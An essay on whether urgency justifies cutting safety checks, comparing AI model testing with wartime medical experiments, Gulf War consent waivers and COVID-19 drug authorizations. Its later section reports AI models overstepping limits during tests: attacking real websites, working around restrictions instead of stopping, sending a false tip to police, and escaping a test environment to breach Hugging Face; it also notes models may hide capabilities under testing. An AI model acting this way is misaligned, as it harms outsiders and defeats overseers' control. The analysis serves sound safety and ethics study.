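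In medicine, testing is the rule and an emergency is a reason to relax it. Clark started from the opposite position. When he wrote, AI companies tested their models voluntarily, and he treated compulsory testing as the emergency measure. On that view, a company that drops a test to save time is returning to normal practice and doesn't have to justify doing so.

In November 2026 several writers again argued that urgency was a reason for restraint. Lifland and colleagues used their new forecast to call for a pause or a substantial slowdown. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concluded from METR's assessment that "we are running out of time", and pointed out that the AI companies could choose to stop. So belief in short timelines doesn't by itself justify dropping safeguards. One must also believe that slowing down is impossible or would hand the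 lead to somebody worse.

### The price of an error when time is short

A company that expects superhuman AI within two years has more to lose from each month of delay than one that expects it in 2045. It also has more to lose from a mistake, because its next few models will be closer to the dangerous level and it will have less time to notice and repair a fault. Lifland and colleagues warn that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, meaning to make it reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. They expect an extremely bad result if a company uses a misaligned one to build the next AI systems.

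In the earlier drug example, the harm stopped once someone found the error. Irreversible harm doesn't stop there.

Häggström compares Sam Altman of OpenAI, who was about to release GPT-5 when Häggström wrote, to a taxi driver. In his example, you are in the taxi with your two closest relatives when a drawbridge begins to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse. A new model offers far more than five minutes, but it puts billions of lives at risk, nobody can reliably calculate the odds, and Altman, unlike the driver, has not asked the people affected. Häggström thinks these last three differences increase the duty to hold back.

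But the taxi analogy leaves out competitors. Someone who accepts the race argument would say that if this driver stops, a worse one will take the wheel and make the jump with the same passengers. Häggström thinks "if we don't do it, someone else will" explains the companies' behaviour but doesn't excuse it. He likens it to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does what suits it best and both end up worse off. This is a good criticism of the industry as a whole, but it gives less guidance to a single company that can't make the others cooperate.

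People disagree about how dangerous the jump is. Häggström puts the current risk of human extinction from AI well into double-digit percentages, an estimate many people would reject. He argues that he shouldn't have to prove it, because developers bear the burden of proof and should show that the risk is small before they release a model.

Häggström doesn't think AI companies' present tests can show that a model is safe. No finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet, and a capable model may recognise a test and hide what it can do. Testers also have to use the model before anyone knows whether it is safe to use. These objections complicate the case against skipping tests, because if a test detects nothing, skipping it does no harm. Häggström concludes that companies should stop until they have better methods. A less pessimistic reader can answer that a test which catches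 half of the dangerous models is well worth a few weeks, as long as nobody treats a pass as proof of safety.

### How "just this once" repeats

A company that skips a check because it believes the decisive moment is close may end up skipping it many times, because AI forecasts spread the chance of that moment over years. People who ask for such an exception usually present it as a single event. Suppose the moment has a 30 percent chance of arriving each year, and the company skips the check on all four models it releases each year. After three years it will have skipped the check twelve times, and there is a 34 percent chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) that the moment still won't have arrived.

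A rate of 30 percent a year is close to the low end of what Lifland and colleagues believe. Their range of 35 to 65 percent covers nearly fourteen months, which works out at about 31 to 60 percent a year if the chance is constant. This is what the two ends imply:

| Releases without the check | Years | Chance nothing has arrived, at 30% a year | Chance nothing has arrived, at 60% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
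| 4 | 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 8 | 2 | 49% | 16% |
| 12 | 3 | 34% | 6% |

On average, the company would skip the check about twelve times before the moment came at the lower rate, and about five times at the higher rate. The problem shrinks as timelines get shorter, but even someone with very short timelines is asking for a policy of skipping the check and should defend it as a policy.

Three years without the predicted event wouldn't refute the forecast either, since an outcome with a 34 percent probability is not surprising. Meanwhile, each release without an incident makes the check look less necessary.

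The risks of the releases add up in the same way. Häggström discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's "Faust parameter", the largest probability of human extinction a person would accept in exchange for the benefits of AI. Aaronson put his own at 2 percent for AI development as a whole. Häggström warns against applying such a number to each release separately. If each release carried a 2 percent risk, the cumulative chance of catastrophe would pass one half at the 35th release, and several companies are releasing models at once.

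### Who estimates the urgency

The people who decide that there is no time for a check are often the people it would delay. They may sincerely believe this and still be wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, suggested in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008) that humans evolved to believe they are acting for the good of the group in situations where their actions tend to benefit themselves. Revolutionaries, for example, may honestly think themselves morally better than the rulers they replace, and then become corrupt in turn.

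If people run on this "corrupted hardware", the feeling that breaking a rule would help everyone is weak evidence that it would. A tribe may then do better to forbid cheating to seize power, even for the tribe's own good, than to permit it whenever the benefits are large enough. Yudkowsky argues for this on consequentialist grounds. A person who cares about results, and knows that their judgement of them is biased, has reason to bind themselves to rules in advance. He applies the argument to the philosophers' thought experiment in which killing one person is certain to save five, and replies that a human being can't have that certainty.

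The evolutionary story is speculative, but the argument depends only on the familiar observation that people tend to judge in their own favour. A reader raised a harder objection with Yudkowsky, about what happens as the stakes grow. If everyone's life depends on the outcome, even someone who distrusts their own judgement may calculate that the rule should give way. But huge stakes also make the calculation easy to abuse, since a small and uncertain probability of saving billions outweighs almost any ordinary rule. Yudkowsky's examples were cheating and killing, and shortening a test from twenty days to five isn't obviously the same kind of act. His essay is a good reason to have someone else check the claim of urgency, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

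Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, made a more pointed accusation in *The AI Timelines Scam* (2019). She argued that companies and researchers gain money and influence when others believe powerful AI is near, and that this distorts what people in the field say. She also described how people use the belief politically, arguing that others will build AI soon and won't make it safe, so "we" must build it first and discuss strategy in private so that the others don't pick up ideas. She saw that this race argument can excuse both secrecy and a claim on resources.

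The blogger Scott Alexander, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, objected to the word "scam" because he thought it blurred the line between fraud and honest but biased reasoning. He accepted that businesses were probably too optimistic about timelines. But most of the people he knew who argued for short timelines worked at nonprofits, and many of those Taylor was criticising were professors. He also argued that a biased source doesn't make the opposite view true, and that a list of biases on one side proves little if nobody looks for similar ones on the other, where there surely are some. For example, a professor whose life's work AI might make obsolete has a motive to think AI is far away.

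Progress since 2019 has favoured the forecasts of the people Taylor criticised. Her point about incentives still holds, because a belief can be both true and convenient, and evidence from inside the companies is now harder to check. METR could publish its main conclusions about Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had secured the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that evidence.

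Anthropic's reason could reflect a safety motive, a commercial one, or both. There is no sign that it cut the evidence to make AI timelines look shorter. METR's staff saw the material and reported that much of it had several plausible interpretations. But outsiders can't weigh those interpretations themselves, and the most influential public forecast of November 2026 relies on METR's estimate more than on any other evidence. If a company later cited that forecast as a reason to shorten its tests, its argument would depend partly on records that a company in the AI race had chosen to withhold.

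### The case for acting faster

The people who sounded most alarmed have a good record. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, and only company leaders had mostly overestimated it, though only slightly. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, wrote that in mid-January she expected the best time horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours. By early March METR had put a new model at about 12 hours, up from five, and she thought her forecast much too conservative, though the uncertainty range for the new figure was 5.3 to 66 hours.

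Anyone who dismissed claims of urgency in these years because they suited the people making them would therefore have made poor predictions. But the forecasting errors matter when deciding whether to take shortcuts. Todd found that events company leaders expected within six months tended to take between six and 18 months. At four releases a year, a company that planned to suspend a check for six months, or two releases, could end up suspending it for 18 months, or six releases.

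People who want to act faster can make their best case by accepting most of the criticisms above and arguing only that safeguards should fit the pace of development. A safeguard is a means to an end, and one designed for a slower pace may no longer serve that end. A three-month outside audit made sense when a company's best model stayed in use for a year. If the company replaces its best model every two months, the audit will end after the model has been replaced. A two-week audit of every model, with the longer study running alongside, might protect people better. Similarly, a safety team that finds a serious flaw in models already in use may do more good by warning other developers today than by waiting for peer review.

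This reply is right about some checks, and it also gives a way to judge requests for faster ones. Those making a request must say which danger the original check was meant to catch and how the faster one will catch it. They must also keep an independent reviewer and set a date on which the change lapses, whatever happens to the forecasts. A request that meets these conditions withstands most of the objections based on repetition and self-interest. The race argument rarely takes this form, because a company that fears losing by a few weeks is reluctant to accept a reviewer who can refuse its request.

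### A proposed code for safety researchers

Safety researchers are under similar pressure when they publish. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposes a code of conduct for them. He starts from the difference between showing that a system can do something and showing that it will never do something. A benchmark score of 99.9 percent is enough to show the first, but the second depends on the remaining 0.1 percent. He therefore argues that the evidence for a safety claim should grow with the severity of the failure it is supposed to rule out, which makes high stakes a reason to raise standards rather than relax them.

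His code has eight principles. Among other things, researchers would register their hypotheses in advance, release code and data before publication, report failures as well as successes, and keep a current list of what they don't know. They would also commission at least one independent team to try to refute any major safety claim. Reviewers would score a paper 0, 1 or 2 on each principle, according to what they could verify.

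Navaie examined ten papers on AI alignment. Nine discussed their limitations substantively, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample is very small, and Navaie scored the papers alone. He calculates that the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28 percent. The result also doesn't show that belief in short timelines causes the lack of checks, because he describes replication as uncommon throughout AI research, including fields where nobody expects a deadline.

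The code does allow secrecy. Some safety work needs it, since a paper on how a model could help build a weapon might itself be dangerous. Researchers who withhold material would have to list it, justify withholding it, explain how others could get access, and state a condition for reconsidering the decision. That condition sets an end point, which informal appeals to urgency lack.

The code is harder to follow when speed matters, because a hostile replication may take months and a team that waits for one will publish after teams that don't. Navaie recognises this and treats adoption as a coordination problem, in which journals, funders and companies would have to adopt the code together so that early adopters aren't at a disadvantage. Until they do, a researcher who expects superhuman AI in 2027 could still follow much of the code by publishing at once, labelling the result as unreplicated,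 and paying another team to start a hostile replication the same day.

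## Risk imposed without consent, in wartime research and in AI tests

An AI company that cuts its safety tests short puts people at risk without asking them. Doctors and officials have done the same in wartime, and they left enough records to trace how they made the decision. They usually began by claiming that the war left them no choice. Someone in authority then granted an exception, people who could not easily refuse bore the risk, and a proper inquiry came years later.

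### Prisoners and the war effort

During the Second World War, disease put large numbers of American soldiers out of action, and doctors began testing treatments on prisoners. At Stateville prison in Illinois, researchers from the University of Chicago infected hundreds of men with malaria to test drugs for troops in the Pacific. The prisoners signed consent forms. When an American court tried Nazi doctors at Nuremberg after the war, defence lawyers cited Stateville to argue that the Americans had experimented on prisoners too. The comparison was poor because the concentration camp victims had no choice at all, but it raised the question of how freely a prisoner can consent.

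Officials had faced that question when they planned a gonorrhoea experiment at the federal prison in Terre Haute, Indiana. *"Ethically Impossible" STD Research in Guatemala from 1946-1948*, the 2011 report of a US presidential bioethics commission, describes their debate. Joseph Moore, chair of the expert committee that advised the government on venereal disease, expected the armed forces to lose seven million working days a year to gonorrhoea, which he compared to losing ten aircraft carriers for the whole year. Researchers therefore wanted to infect men deliberately to find out which drugs or ointments prevented the disease.

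At first the officials took consent seriously. A.N. Richards, head of the wartime Committee on Medical Research, insisted on volunteers who had signed a statement after a full explanation of the risks. Moore's committee ruled out psychiatric patients because they could not consent, and soldiers because nobody could keep them away from women for six months and the armed forces would not spare them from training or combat. Prisoners already lived apart from women and under medical supervision, and the committee guessed that many would want to help win the war.

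The later objections were mostly about lawsuits and bad publicity. James Paullin, president of the American Medical Association, thought the experiment scientifically worthwhile but voted against it because he feared that "a very unscrupulous lawyer" would get hold of the details and that the signed waivers would not protect the doctors. Vannevar Bush, who ran the wartime research office, asked the government's lawyers for advice. The attorney general and the assistant solicitor general agreed that the problem was political, not legal. The assistant solicitor general added that such criticism should not hold up the work in a "time of war". Bush approved the experiment in March 1943.

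James Bennett, the director of the federal prisons, forbade any promise of a pardon but allowed a payment of $100, worth roughly $1,300 in 2011. He also told Moore to keep the experiment secret to protect prison morale. The consent form explained, in slang as well as medical terms, how the doctors would infect the men and what could go wrong. At the end, each man received a letter of commendation to the parole board, though it is unclear whether anyone had told him to expect one.

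The doctors tried to infect 241 prisoners but never found a reliable method, so they could not test any preventive treatment. In February 1944 the project's leader, John Mahoney, asked whether he should stop. Moore's committee told him to carry on, because such an opportunity was unlikely to arise again "unless under the impetus of a future war". Officials had approved the experiment to meet a wartime medical need, but the committee later prolonged it because the war gave researchers rare access to human subjects. Mahoney gave up the experiment that summer.

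Some of the same researchers then moved to Guatemala. Between 1946 and 1948 they deliberately exposed 1,308 prisoners, soldiers and psychiatric patients to syphilis, gonorrhoea or another venereal disease without informed consent, and recorded some form of treatment for only 678. The commission concluded that the researchers knew the ethical standards and ignored them. A member of the commission told the University of Virginia that the Terre Haute prisoners, by contrast, had been genuine volunteers. The US government apologised for the Guatemala experiments in the autumn of 2010 (Associated Press, 2011).

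The war had ended before the Guatemala experiments, so military urgency can't explain them. The commission points out that the researchers in Guatemala had less reason to worry about American courts and newspapers, which had been officials' main concerns about Terre Haute.

### Drugs that soldiers could not refuse

The American government made its most explicit wartime exception to informed consent in 1990. Iraq, which had used chemical weapons against Iran and against its own Kurdish population, invaded Kuwait that August. The US Defense Department wanted to protect its troops with two products that the FDA had not approved for the purpose. One was pyridostigmine bromide, a drug for a muscle disease, which soldiers would take before an attack with the nerve gas soman so that antidotes given afterwards would work better. The other was a vaccine against botulinum toxin. Laboratory workers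 had used the vaccine for more than 20 years.

The law required consent from anyone who received an unapproved drug, unless the experts giving it judged that consent was "not feasible" or against the person's interests. The FDA had applied the first exception only to patients who were physically or mentally unable to answer. In October 1990, Enrique Mendez, the assistant secretary of defense for health, asked the agency to read it more broadly. The FDA's *Informed Consent for Human Drugs and Biologics* (1990), the rule that granted his request, includes his letter. Mendez accepted the need for consent in peacetime, "but military combat is different". He argued that a soldier who refuses protection and collapses endangers his whole unit, and that his commander can't excuse him from the mission and shouldn't send him into it unprotected.

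This is a serious argument. A soldier in a tank crew who refuses a drug may endanger the rest of the crew, while a hospital patient who refuses one mostly risks their own life. The planned dose of pyridostigmine was also only 10 to 15 percent of the usual dose for myasthenia gravis, and nobody could ethically expose people to nerve gas to test whether the drug worked.

For the same reason, all the evidence that pyridostigmine worked came from animals. The campaign group Public Citizen later argued that the military almost certainly had data suggesting that the drug could make the antidotes less effective against two other nerve agents, sarin and VX. If so, whether taking the drug was in a soldier's interest depended on which nerve agent Iraq used.

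The FDA's rule took effect on 21 December 1990, the day it was published, and the agency invited public comments afterwards. It allowed the FDA commissioner to waive consent for one drug at a time, in a specific military operation. The commissioner had to find that no satisfactory alternative existed and that withholding the drug would be against the soldiers' best interests, and a military ethics review board had to agree. A waiver expired when the operation ended, or after a year if it was not renewed. By 8 January 1991 the commissioner had approved waivers for both products.

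In October 1990 an army ethics board reviewed the botulinum vaccine and recommended asking soldiers for their consent. A second military board later approved its use without consent. The FDA reported in *Human Drugs and Biologics; Determination That Informed Consent Is NOT Feasible* (1999) that it found this out only after the war and could not establish whether the second board knew of the first board's decision. An ethics board's refusal does not protect people if the applicant can go to another board without disclosing it.

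A 1972 law also barred the Defense Department from spending money on human research without consent. *The History of the Interim Rule*, a chapter in a RAND Corporation study of the episode, reports that the department's lawyers concluded the law did not apply because the soldiers would be receiving treatment. They argued that Congress had been thinking of abuses in clinical research, and that these drugs were for protecting troops. This was a reasonable reading of the law, and a federal judge later accepted it. But calling the drugs treatment removed a protection that soldiers would otherwise have had, without adding to what was known about the drugs.

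### What happened in the Gulf

More than 250,000 service members took pyridostigmine. In one corps of about 41,650 soldiers, roughly half reported side effects, most of them tolerable, and there were 483 visits to a clinic or aid station. The military gave about 8,000 doses of the botulinum vaccine.

The military didn't have enough vaccine for everyone at risk, so commanders in the Gulf made vaccination voluntary. General Robert Belihar, the chief surgeon there, later asked why anyone would make a vaccine compulsory when there wasn't enough for everyone. Making vaccination voluntary undid the original case for waiving consent, which was that the safety of the unit left no room for personal preference. The FDA concluded that the grounds for a waiver no longer existed, and that the military therefore needed ordinary written consent but had not routinely obtained it.

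Mendez had argued against the soldiers' right to refuse but not against their right to know, and the FDA granted the waivers largely because the Defense Department promised to tell soldiers what they were taking. The department broke that promise for pyridostigmine, and later admitted that information about side effects mostly had not reached individual service members. Some soldiers took the wrong amount, and others ignored the order to take it.

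Lack of time was part of the reason. The RAND history notes that officials spent three months on the rule and fighting began about a week after the waivers. It also cites the long chain of communication from Washington to the Gulf and changes that commanders there made to the policy. But the department had been discussing these drugs since August, so it could have printed and shipped the information sheets well before January.

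Because records were poor, soldiers who had lost the right to refuse a drug also lost much of their chance of finding out whether it had harmed them. Many veterans became ill after the war, and investigators considered pyridostigmine a possible cause, especially in combination with an insect repellent that troops had used. But soldiers had taken the tablets themselves, with no reliable record of how many each took, and vaccine records were inconsistent. In 1996, a presidential advisory committee said there was little chance of ever getting reliable data on who had received the drug or the vaccine.

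### A temporary rule that lasted nearly nine years

A soldier in Saudi Arabia sued under the name John Doe on 11 January 1991. The trial judge dismissed the case within three weeks, holding that courts shouldn't review a military decision of this kind and that the rule was lawful anyway.

The D.C. Circuit decided the appeal, *John Doe v. Louis W. Sullivan* (1991), in July, after the war had ended. Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for a two-to-one majority, held that courts could review the FDA's rule. She then upheld it because the law's phrase "not feasible" was vague enough to cover combat, and courts defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Clarence Thomas dissented, arguing that the dispute had ended with the war.

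The government had argued that Doe's challenge came too late, because this war had ended, and too early, because the next one hadn't begun. Ginsburg saw that this would let soldiers challenge the rule only during a crisis, when judges are least likely to interfere. Soldiers might not learn of a waiver until after they had taken the drug, since the rule didn't require anyone to publish the request or the approval. The court accepted Doe's argument that judges should review such rules, but he got no protection from the decision.

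The waivers ended on 15 March 1991, less than eleven weeks after the first approval. The interim rule that allowed them was not subject to the one-year limit, and it lasted eight years and nine months. The D.C. Circuit had remarked in a footnote that rules labelled "interim" can last a long time.

The advisory committee said both agencies had deliberated carefully in 1990, but it criticised the FDA for failing to produce anything better in the five years after the war. Public Citizen and two veterans' groups petitioned for repeal in 1996. The next year the FDA asked for comments on whether to keep the rule, and 119 of the 134 it received were in favour of repeal. Only two were in favour of keeping the rule as it stood, one of them from the Defense Department. People who write to an agency aren't a fair sample of the public, but many of these were veterans and soldiers, the people the rule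 affected most.

In 1998 Congress gave the president alone the power to waive consent in military operations. The FDA revoked the old rule on 5 October 1999 and replaced it with much stricter conditions. Soldiers must receive a written information sheet before they take the drug. The Defense Department must be able to track each dose to the person who took it, follow up on their health and keep working towards full approval of the drug. The ethics board must include at least three members from outside the federal government, and the department must submit the minutes of the board's meetings.

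Congress also added a new ground for waiving consent, that asking for it would not be in the interests of national security. The president must apply the FDA's conditions when waiving consent because getting it is not feasible or not in the soldiers' best interests, but the law sets no standard for the national security ground. A president could therefore avoid the FDA's conditions by citing national security.

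The 1999 rule was also "interim". The FDA later sent a final version to the White House budget office and then withdrew it, according to the Pink Sheet's *FDA military informed consent rule back to drawing board*. The 1999 wording was still in force in June 2026. Under the law behind the rule, a federal judge ruled in October 2004 that the military's compulsory anthrax vaccination was illegal without consent or a presidential waiver, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Doe #1 v. Rumsfeld*.

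### The emergency room rule of 1996

The FDA wrote another exception to informed consent while the Gulf War rule was still in force, and took much longer over it. Like the Declaration of Helsinki's exception for unconscious patients, it covers people whose treatment cannot wait for consent, such as those in cardiac arrest. The agency and its critics spent about three years on meetings, a congressional hearing and a public forum before the FDA published the rule in October 1996.

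The regulation in eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* allows an ethics board to approve a trial without consent if the patients' lives are in danger, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and the research could directly benefit them. Researchers must consult representatives of the communities the patients will come from. They must publicly disclose the plans and risks before they start, and the results when they finish. An independent data monitoring board must oversee the trial. If time allows, researchers must try to reach a family member, who can object. They must tell the patient or the family about the trial as soon as they can, and the patient can leave it at any point.

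The rule also requires an ethics board that rejects a study to give its reasons in writing. The company or institution behind the study must pass those reasons on to the FDA and to any other board that reviews the same or a very similar study. Under a similar rule in 1990, the second board would have received the army board's advice.

| | Military rule, 1990 | Emergency research rule, 1996 | Military rule, 1999 |
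|---|---|---|---|
| Who can waive consent | FDA commissioner | Ethics board, with the agreement of a doctor outside the study | President |
| What people learn | FDA considers what the military plans to tell them | Patient or family hears as soon as feasible | Written sheet before the drug |
| Notice to the public | None required | Before and after the study | As soon as practicable, unless classified |
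| How long it lasts | One year or the operation, renewable | One study | One year at most, renewable |

Consulting a community is a weak substitute for asking the patient, who may never have heard of the trial, but it makes researchers defend the plan to people who might end up in it. The conditions still allow such research. MDedge reported that, at one count after the rule took effect, the FDA had received 56 requests, and 21 studies had taken place, were under way or were about to start.

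The two exceptions also rest on different reasons. The emergency patients were unable to give or refuse consent, whereas the soldiers could have done either, but the Defense Department was not willing to accept a refusal.

### Why research rules miss the people AI tests affect

An AI company can harm outsiders when it tests a model with internet access, and American research law mostly doesn't protect them. The FDA's consent rules apply to clinical studies of the products it regulates, such as drugs and medical devices, so they don't cover an ordinary test of a general-purpose AI model. The other main set of federal rules, the Common Rule, applies to research that federal agencies carry out or fund, so a company that pays for its own tests usually doesn't need an ethics board to review them.

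Extending these rules to every company wouldn't solve the problem, because they protect only research subjects. The eCFR defines a subject as a person who receives the product under test or serves as a comparison, and the Common Rule defines one, roughly, as a person about whom researchers collect information. Someone whose website an AI model breaks into during a test fits neither definition. They are more like a pedestrian hit by an experimental car. Laws on computer crime and negligence may help them afterwards, but nobody has the job of refusing permission beforehand.

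In 1990 the Defense Department's lawyers had to argue that a consent law did not apply to the department. AI companies have rarely needed to argue this, because legislators wrote the consent rules with doctors and patients in mind.

### Tests that reached real websites

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during pre-release security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) put this down to a misunderstanding between the company and a testing partner, which left the test environment connected to the internet. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported that one model attacked a real company's website in four runs, and that Anthropic had notified everyone affected.

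The mistaken connection explains how the models reached real systems, but it doesn't fully explain what they did there. According to a September assessment by Anthropic, when the company edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the systems were real, its model Claude Mythos 5 still attacked them, while acknowledging that real harm was more likely. The company also stressed that the models had stuck to their assigned exercises, had never hidden evidence and had sometimes tried to stop.

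On 9 October Anthropic published a wider review, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, during tests and everyday use inside the company. In most of these cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

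In one case, in July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, which presumably limited the damage. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times. They had good reason to object, because only Anthropic had the records showing where the tip came from, and a false lead in a murder case can waste detectives' time or point them at an innocent person.

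A company could borrow from the emergency research rule when it can't ask outsiders for consent in advance. It could publish a description of any test that can reach the live internet, give website owners someone to contact, and commit to telling them within a set time if something goes wrong. If a test involves a particular organisation's website, the company could ask that organisation for permission.

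Cutting off the internet, as Anthropic did, protects outsiders better than any notice. However, a model may behave differently on an imitation website, so testers could miss a problem that appears after release. That is a reason to build better imitations or find willing partners, but it doesn't justify running the test on a police force that doesn't know it is taking part.

### The alert at OpenAI

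In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that an internal OpenAI team had noticed models breaking the limits of their tests about a month before an automatic alert on 27 June. The staff on call looked into the alert and decided the test did not need to stop.

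The main part of the attack began on 8 July, eleven days after that decision. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own models were responsible and said so publicly on 21 July. Nobody at OpenAI could have warned Hugging Face during the attack, because nobody there knew about it.

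OpenAI has since conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It would be unfair to judge the staff on call as if they had known what was coming, since an alert that looks decisive in August may have looked routine in June. The arrangement is easier to criticise, because the people who could stop the test worked for the company running it, while the people at risk were outside the company and had no say. No outsider filled the role that a data monitoring board has in a clinical trial.

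The outside investigation left the decision of 27 June largely unexamined, because OpenAI asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to analyse only the events between 7 and 13 July. Their 91-page analysis drew on about 1,300 records of what the models had done. The public relies on OpenAI's own account of the earlier decision. That may change, since Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company and other states have asked it to preserve documents. This scrutiny began within weeks, while OpenAI was still pausing some of its work on new models, whereas the FDA took more than six years to set out what had gone wrong in the Gulf.

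Neither Axios nor Forlini attributes the decision to let the test continue to urgency, a belief in short timelines, competition or government pressure. Forlini blames inadequate monitoring, and Axios adds that OpenAI's training may have accidentally rewarded some of the behaviour. The accounts of Anthropic's security tests give a faulty set-up as the cause. A company in less of a hurry might have checked its test environments more carefully, but there is no direct evidence that haste was the cause. In the Gulf, officials had to claim military necessity and obtain a waiver before they could give soldiers unapproved drugs without consent. No rule had required OpenAI or Anthropic to get consent from the outsiders they put at risk, so neither company needed to claim an emergency.

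## Treatments adopted on weak evidence during COVID-19

Unlike American soldiers in the Gulf War, who could not refuse unapproved drugs, patients in the spring of 2020 were asking for unproven ones, and regulators had to decide whether to allow them. The FDA authorized hydroxychloroquine in March and convalescent plasma, the antibody-containing part of blood from people who have recovered, in August. Large randomized trials later found that neither reduced deaths among patients hospitalized with COVID-19.

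### Hydroxychloroquine

Fortune (2024) traces the enthusiasm for hydroxychloroquine to a French study of 36 patients, published in March 2020. Doctors gave the drug to 20 patients, six of whom also took the antibiotic azithromycin, and compared them with the other 16. On the sixth day, 70 percent of the treated patients tested negative for the virus, against 12.5 percent of the others. All six who took both drugs tested negative, according to the review *Should azithromycin be used to treat COVID-19?*. *COVID-19 Research*, an article on "speed science", reports that the journal received the paper on 16 March and accepted it the next day.

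The researchers had not assigned patients at random, and the average ages of the two groups differed by about 14 years. *Hydroxychloroquine and Coronavirus Disease 2019*, a later review, lists worse problems. Doctors had started 26 patients on the drug, but the researchers left six out of the results. Three of those six had gone into intensive care and one had died. Leaving out the sickest treated patients can make even a harmful drug look good. Five of the 16 untreated patients had no test result for the sixth day, which made the untreated group look more infected than the tests showed. When other scientists re-analysed the data without the missing results, they found no difference between the groups.

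The FDA authorized hydroxychloroquine and its close relative chloroquine on 28 March, eleven days after the journal accepted the French paper. The authorization covered only hospital patients who could not join a trial. FDA's *Request for Emergency Use Authorization For Use of Chloroquine Phosphate or Hydroxychloroquine* (2020) described the clinical evidence as "anecdotal".

The agency had reasons beyond the French study. A short report on 100 patients in China had also claimed an improvement, and doctors knew the drug's side effects well from using it to treat malaria and lupus. They were already prescribing it so widely for COVID-19 that lupus patients and the trials risked running short of it.

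There was also political pressure. President Trump had promoted the drug in public, and the FDA acted at the request of BARDA, the federal agency that develops and buys medicines for emergencies. Rick Bright, BARDA's director at the time, later filed a whistleblower complaint (MedCity News, 2020) alleging that his superiors had pressed him to make the drug widely available. His complaint is one side of a dispute, but it makes government pressure a possible cause alongside the urgency of the epidemic. Commercial competition is an unlikely cause because hydroxychloroquine is cheap and several companies make it.

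RECOVERY, the British trial that began the same month, settled the question for hospital patients. *Current COVID-19 treatments* reports that, in the final count, 421 of the 1,561 patients who received hydroxychloroquine (27.0 percent) died within 28 days, compared with 790 of the 3,155 who received usual care (25.0 percent). Chance could explain the difference, but the result was consistent with at most a 3 percent relative reduction in deaths.

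*Efficacy and Safety of Hydroxychloroquine for Hospitalized COVID-19 Patients* pooled 13 randomised trials with 18,540 patients. Deaths within 30 days were 8 percent more common with the drug, with a plausible range from no increase to 16 percent. Serious side effects were 24 percent more common. If 25 of every 100 patients would die without the drug, an 8 percent increase means two more deaths. The pooled trials had barely enough patients to detect a harm of that size.

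The FDA revoked the authorization on 15 June, after 79 days. Its memo explaining the decision (FDA, 2020) shows how little the agency had learned from the emergency use. By late May the national stockpile had sent out about 2.4 million courses of treatment. Hospitals were supposed to report each patient's outcome, but BARDA had received outcomes for only 1,763 patients. About 32 percent of them had died, but most of the 1,763 had been severely or critically ill to begin with. Without a comparison group, nobody could tell from these reports whether the drug had helped or harmed patients, a question the RECOVERY trial answered with 4,716 patients.

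The same memo describes an error that reviewers found without a trial. In the laboratory, the drug stopped the virus once it reached a certain concentration in the fluid around the cells. Early papers had compared that concentration with the total amount of drug in lung tissue, where most of the drug is inside cells. FDA reviewers calculated that the free drug in a patient's lungs would fall far below the level needed, and that a dose large enough to reach it would be toxic. They submitted this analysis in mid-May, but the agency had relied on the same papers in March. A closer reading then, which would have taken days rather than months, might have raised the doubt before the authorization.

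Elsevier, the publisher, did not retract the French paper until December 2024, long after the authorization ended. In 2020 the journal had published a reviewer's opinion that the results did "not justify any conclusion at all", but it did not retract the paper (Retraction Watch, 2020). According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, Elsevier eventually cited concerns about research ethics and said that three of the paper's authors had raised doubts about its methods and conclusions.

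Supporters of hydroxychloroquine objected that the hospital trials had treated people too late. *The PRINCIPLE randomised controlled open label platform trial of hydroxychloroquine*, published in 2025, tested the drug on people at home. Seven of the 190 people who took it went into hospital or died, compared with six of the 194 who did not take it. Those who took it reported recovering in a median of seven days instead of nine, but they knew what they were taking, which can affect how people say they feel. The trial was too small to rule out a modest increase or decrease in hospital admissions.

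### Convalescent plasma

Doctors have used plasma from recovered patients against infections for more than a century, on the theory that the donor's antibodies will fight the infection until the patient makes their own. From April 2020, the FDA let American hospitals give it to COVID-19 patients through an "expanded access" programme, which makes an unapproved treatment available outside trials. The programme gave plasma to all of its more than 100,000 patients, so it had no control group.

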